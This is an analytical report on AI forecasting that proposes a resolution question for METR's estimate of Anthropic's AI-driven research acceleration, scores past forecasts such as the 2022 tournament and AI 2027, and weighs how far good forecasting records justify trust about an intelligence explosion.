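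### The question to ask in January 2026

A question written in January 2026 would have needed its own baseline and measure, because Anthropic's current threshold belongs to a policy framework that dates from February 24. Staff reported much more help from AI in November 2025 than in September, which was a good reason to end the baseline in October. Asking for a number rather than a yes or no would also have kept the outcome from depending on whether the acceleration was 1.9-fold or twofold.

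> How many times as fast did the capabilities of Anthropic's models improve from October 1, 2025 to October 1, 2026 as from March 1, 2024 to October 1, 2025? The answer is the central estimate in the first qualifying report published before January 1, 2027 (UTC). The report must come from METR, the UK AI Security Institute or another outside evaluator that Anthropic doesn't pay. Free access and free use of AI models don't count as payment. The evaluator must have seen benchmark scores for Anthropic's released and unreleased models. The estimate must compare yearly rates of improvement on an index that combines at least 20 benchmarks, using only Anthropic's models and dating unreleased ones by when most employees could use them. Start and end dates may differ from those above by up to 45 days. If the report gives several estimates, the one from its main analysis counts, rounded to one decimal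 place. If it has no main analysis, the median counts. The estimate counts even if Anthropic has redacted the underlying scores. If no qualifying report appears, the question is annulled.

Three companion questions would cover what this one leaves out.

1. Will a qualifying report appear before the deadline?
2. If it puts the factor at 1.5 or more, will the evaluator's best guess be that AI caused at least half of the acceleration? The evaluator decides how to treat compute that Anthropic bought because of AI.
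3. What is the same ratio for Anthropic's public models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using straight-line fits to the scores available on January 1, 2027?

METR's assessment would resolve the main question at 1.9 and the first two companion questions as yes. Anyone could calculate the answer to the third without access to Anthropic, and it should also be close to 2 if nostalgebraist is right that the change is visible in public scores. A result near 1 would mean that the acceleration METR measured depends heavily on unreleased models or internal benchmarks.

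## How forecasts on these questions have scored

Between 2022 and 2026, most forecasters underestimated AI capabilities and revenue. Very few resolved forecasts were about AI speeding up AI research, and the one closest to that topic was badly wrong.

### Specialists and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in fields such as AI and climate. They answered up to 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that both groups gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

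| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Math Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The gold medal question decided Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano. The specialists did better on all four questions, but all four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than people expected. Counted as one surprise, the outcomes favor the specialists' view of AI by somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. That is probably closer to the truth than the ratio of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent.

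The specialists' lead may not come from better judgment either. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and that made their forecasts less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be more accurate in AI.

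Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. The Institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

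The tournament also showed no sign that accurate short-run forecasters share a view of long-run risk. Correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, so the scores give no reason to prefer the forecasters most worried about AI or those least worried. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

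More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. The outcome will provide a little evidence about AI progress and some about how Bostrom uses the term "AGI".

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited 421 people, mostly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

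| Question | Value near the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
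| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although the one for FrontierMath was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publicizing that their models were good at hacking.

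Forecasts of real-world effects were worse. The median revenue forecast was a little over half the actual figure, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even if respondents had known that and expected revenue to triple, their forecast of $19.2 billion would still have been too low. Public concern about technology hardly changed.

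The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings went up. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, and the outcome of a question about a company's rating depends partly on the company's own decisions. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI stopped tracking that category.

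About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. An average of 81% of these ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, so these respondents judged their uncertainty about right there. They were overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. The two groups were almost equally accurate, and the later group's very slight lead could easily be chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because they think the benchmarks leave out most of what matters. A benchmark result can't settle that disagreement about timelines. Forecasters in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had said much the same about RE-Bench.

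### Grading AI 2027 by its speed

The AI 2027 scenario describes AI progress month by month, so the pace of real progress can be compared with it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

A pace multiplier of this kind divides the time it took to reach some value in the scenario by the time it took in reality. When the scenario came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June, two months after its release. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after the release, so the multiplier is roughly 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

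Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the multipliers by averaging within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To see why the two methods can differ, suppose a scenario makes six predictions about computing power, all exactly on pace at 1.0, plus one about valuation at 0.3 and one about uplift at 0.2. The average of the eight predictions is 0.81, but the average of the three categories is 0.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo think averaging individual predictions is the worse method, and they are right when a scenario makes many similar predictions about one thing.

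The choice greatly affects the dates. AI 2027 describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would end about a year earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the slower version for an expected slowdown in computing power and hiring, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

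The group's score on METR's 80% time horizon depends on which of its forecasts is graded. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

By July 2026, more data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method. They had also dropped some predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Scores on one of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, had risen by only a fifth of the predicted amount, so part of the improvement probably comes from the change in which predictions were counted.

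An average like this isn't much use for judging the scenario's central claim, that AI will speed up AI research. The multiplier for that speed-up was far below the others in both gradings, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. They were grading their forecast against their own estimate of the speed-up, which nobody had measured well.

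### A chance of under 4%

The same group's AI Futures Model produces a probability for almost any pace of progress at any date. In August 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive of the three authors', it implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times by November. Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that the speed-up was already 1.7 times.

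The 1.7 comes from METR's estimate that the pace doubled and its guess that AI caused 80% of the increase. If the pace rose by a factor of *P* and AI caused a share *s* of the increase, then without AI it would have risen by a factor of 1 + (1 − *s*)(*P* − 1). Dividing *P* by that factor gives the AI-driven speed-up.

| Overall pace | AI's share of the increase | AI-driven speed-up |
|---|---|---|
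| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9 (METR's main measurement) | 80% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 (low, but no surprise to METR) | 80% | 1.2 |
| 3 (high, but no surprise to METR) | 80% | 2.1 |

On METR's main measurement, the event narrowly failed to happen. The model would presumably have given 1.6 a very low probability too, so this result does little to support the model, but the table shows how much the miss depends on two uncertain numbers.

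Greenblatt's forecast has the same problem. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This forecast was much too low if METR's central figures are right, but close if AI caused only half of a doubling. A year earlier, Greenblatt had been surprised by slower progress than expected, having seen reasonably good arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, when the best model's was a little over two.

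The AI Futures group changed its forecasts a great deal between August and November. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all the group's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. One method kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate of a 1.7 speed-up in November. The median arrival date in the remaining futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because most of the futures that had reached 1.7 by November were growing faster than that. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

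Discarding futures this way treats METR's estimate as exact. Someone who still trusted the model should have updated less. Suppose METR had a 50% chance of publishing roughly this estimate if the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was lower. These numbers are invented, but they would raise a 4% prior on a speed-up of at least 1.7 to only 17%. A much larger update makes sense if the estimate is a reason to distrust the model itself. Lifland and colleagues did conclude that the model was wrong, though their preliminary search for the reason reached no firm answer.

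The forecasters call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. It could have that much influence because it measured the quantity they were trying to predict. In August they had to infer the pace from staff surveys and private estimates of uplift, using assumptions about how labor turns into research progress. But the step from "twice as fast" to "1.7 times because of AI" uses the 80% figure. The reasoning behind that figure is redacted, so they couldn't check the most important input to their new forecasts.

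Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, thinks people should have shifted months earlier because the companies had been describing this acceleration all along. Kokotajlo and colleagues' updates give this view some support. In April they had already moved their median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after coding agents improved faster than they expected, and their August update moved slightly earlier again. Three moves in the same direction suggest that they were adjusting too slowly, though even a good forecaster would make three such moves in a row about a quarter of the time.

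*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people have now moved too far. Tadepalli had earlier shown that AI could explain METR's result if it made researchers seven times as fast. On the same model, a company with that much uplift should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI, which few researchers would accept. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models. That implies an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of only about 1.1. But the question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so the true uplift must be larger. Tadepalli also expects it to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

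### Checking forecasts before the deadline

Todd (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who expected what those executives promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

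Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute that began in the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and Todd joined it in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
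| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast higher scores than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but was still far too low. One reason was that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The other was that Todd thought in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark score near zero can be much closer to rising quickly than it looks.

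The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

These results overstate how one-sided the errors were, because in October we can already tell that a forecast for the end of 2026 is too low, if the value has passed it, but not that it is too high. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue may well prove too high, but nobody could mark it wrong in October. The errors were milder among forecasts that had already come due. Most people expected 4% of work tasks to involve AI by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters, Todd included, were also right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

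Time-horizon forecasts are also hard to score because the measurement became unreliable before the deadline. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered this much too conservative and guessed more than 100. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February would give between 80 and 100 hours by the end of December. The original forecast was almost certainly too low, but METR's estimates became unreliable above 16 hours, so the size of the error is unknown. The panel's forecasts of when the 80% horizon would reach three hours are easier to score, since METR could reliably measure that length, and they were about eight months later than the actual date.

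The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes new time horizon forecasts that the panel gave in June 2026, which have not resolved yet. Readers also need to know what the panel's members were predicting. After the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* appeared, readers pointed out that one question had asked people to predict how others would judge the outcome rather than the outcome itself, and the Institute revised its report.

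### Whether good scorers deserve trust about an explosion

Suppose one person gives an intelligence explosion by 2030 a 40% chance and another gives it 5%. If we trust them equally, the average is 22.5%. If the first has the specialists' record on the four AI questions from 2022 and the second has the superforecasters', weighting them by those records raises the average to 39% when the questions count as four independent tests, but only to about 30% when they count as one surprise. The later question sets add less than their length suggests, because most of their surprises also have a single cause, which is that AI stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024.

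Both calculations assume that whatever made someone right about benchmarks also produced their forecast of an explosion. People chose these questions because the answers would be public within a year or two, which favors questions about test scores and revenue. Even the panel's survey on the feedback loop, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, used questions about things like company valuations and hiring.

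Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages. More capable AI must supply more research labor, that labor must increase total research effort even if computing power stays fixed, and that effort must produce still more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than expected. The findings are weaker evidence on the second, because a doubled pace rules out only the view that computing power was already a severe bottleneck. Computing power could still become one. If AI didn't cause the speed-up, progress must have become easier for some other reason, which would strengthen the third stage. Davidson updated strongly toward early automation of AI research but only moderately toward an explosion after it.

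The best argument for trusting the bullish forecasters is that they predicted a sequence of events. AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would become useful first, then revenue would grow quickly, then AI would speed up research. The first two have happened, at roughly three quarters of the predicted speed or faster. METR's estimate for the third was five months ahead of the scenario. That result, the one closest to the explosion itself, was more extreme than even Kokotajlo had expected. It is now harder for skeptics to argue, as they could before November, that the bullish forecasters were only good at predicting test scores.

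But the same result is also the best reason for doubt. Less than three months ahead, the people who had thought hardest about the feedback loop put the chance that it would be as strong as it was at under 4%. They erred on the cautious side, which supports their general outlook, but such a large miss means that their model of the loop was poor, and a poor model could just as easily be wrong about what comes next. Tadepalli adds that METR's report doesn't address the step from automated AI research to superintelligence, where many people with long timelines expect progress to stall for lack of data from other fields.

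Scoring also favors forecasters who extrapolate the trend, but they would miss the start of an intelligence explosion because it would depart from that trend. In the 2022 tournament, nobody reliably beat trend extrapolation, and Todd's forecasts would have been better if they had followed the recent trend more closely. Until an explosion began, someone who always extrapolated would score better than someone who predicted one every year.

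The record therefore supports giving much more weight to the forecasters who scored better when the question is what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. It justifies only a small shift toward them on whether the acceleration will sustain itself, because no one has yet scored a forecast that depended on the answer.
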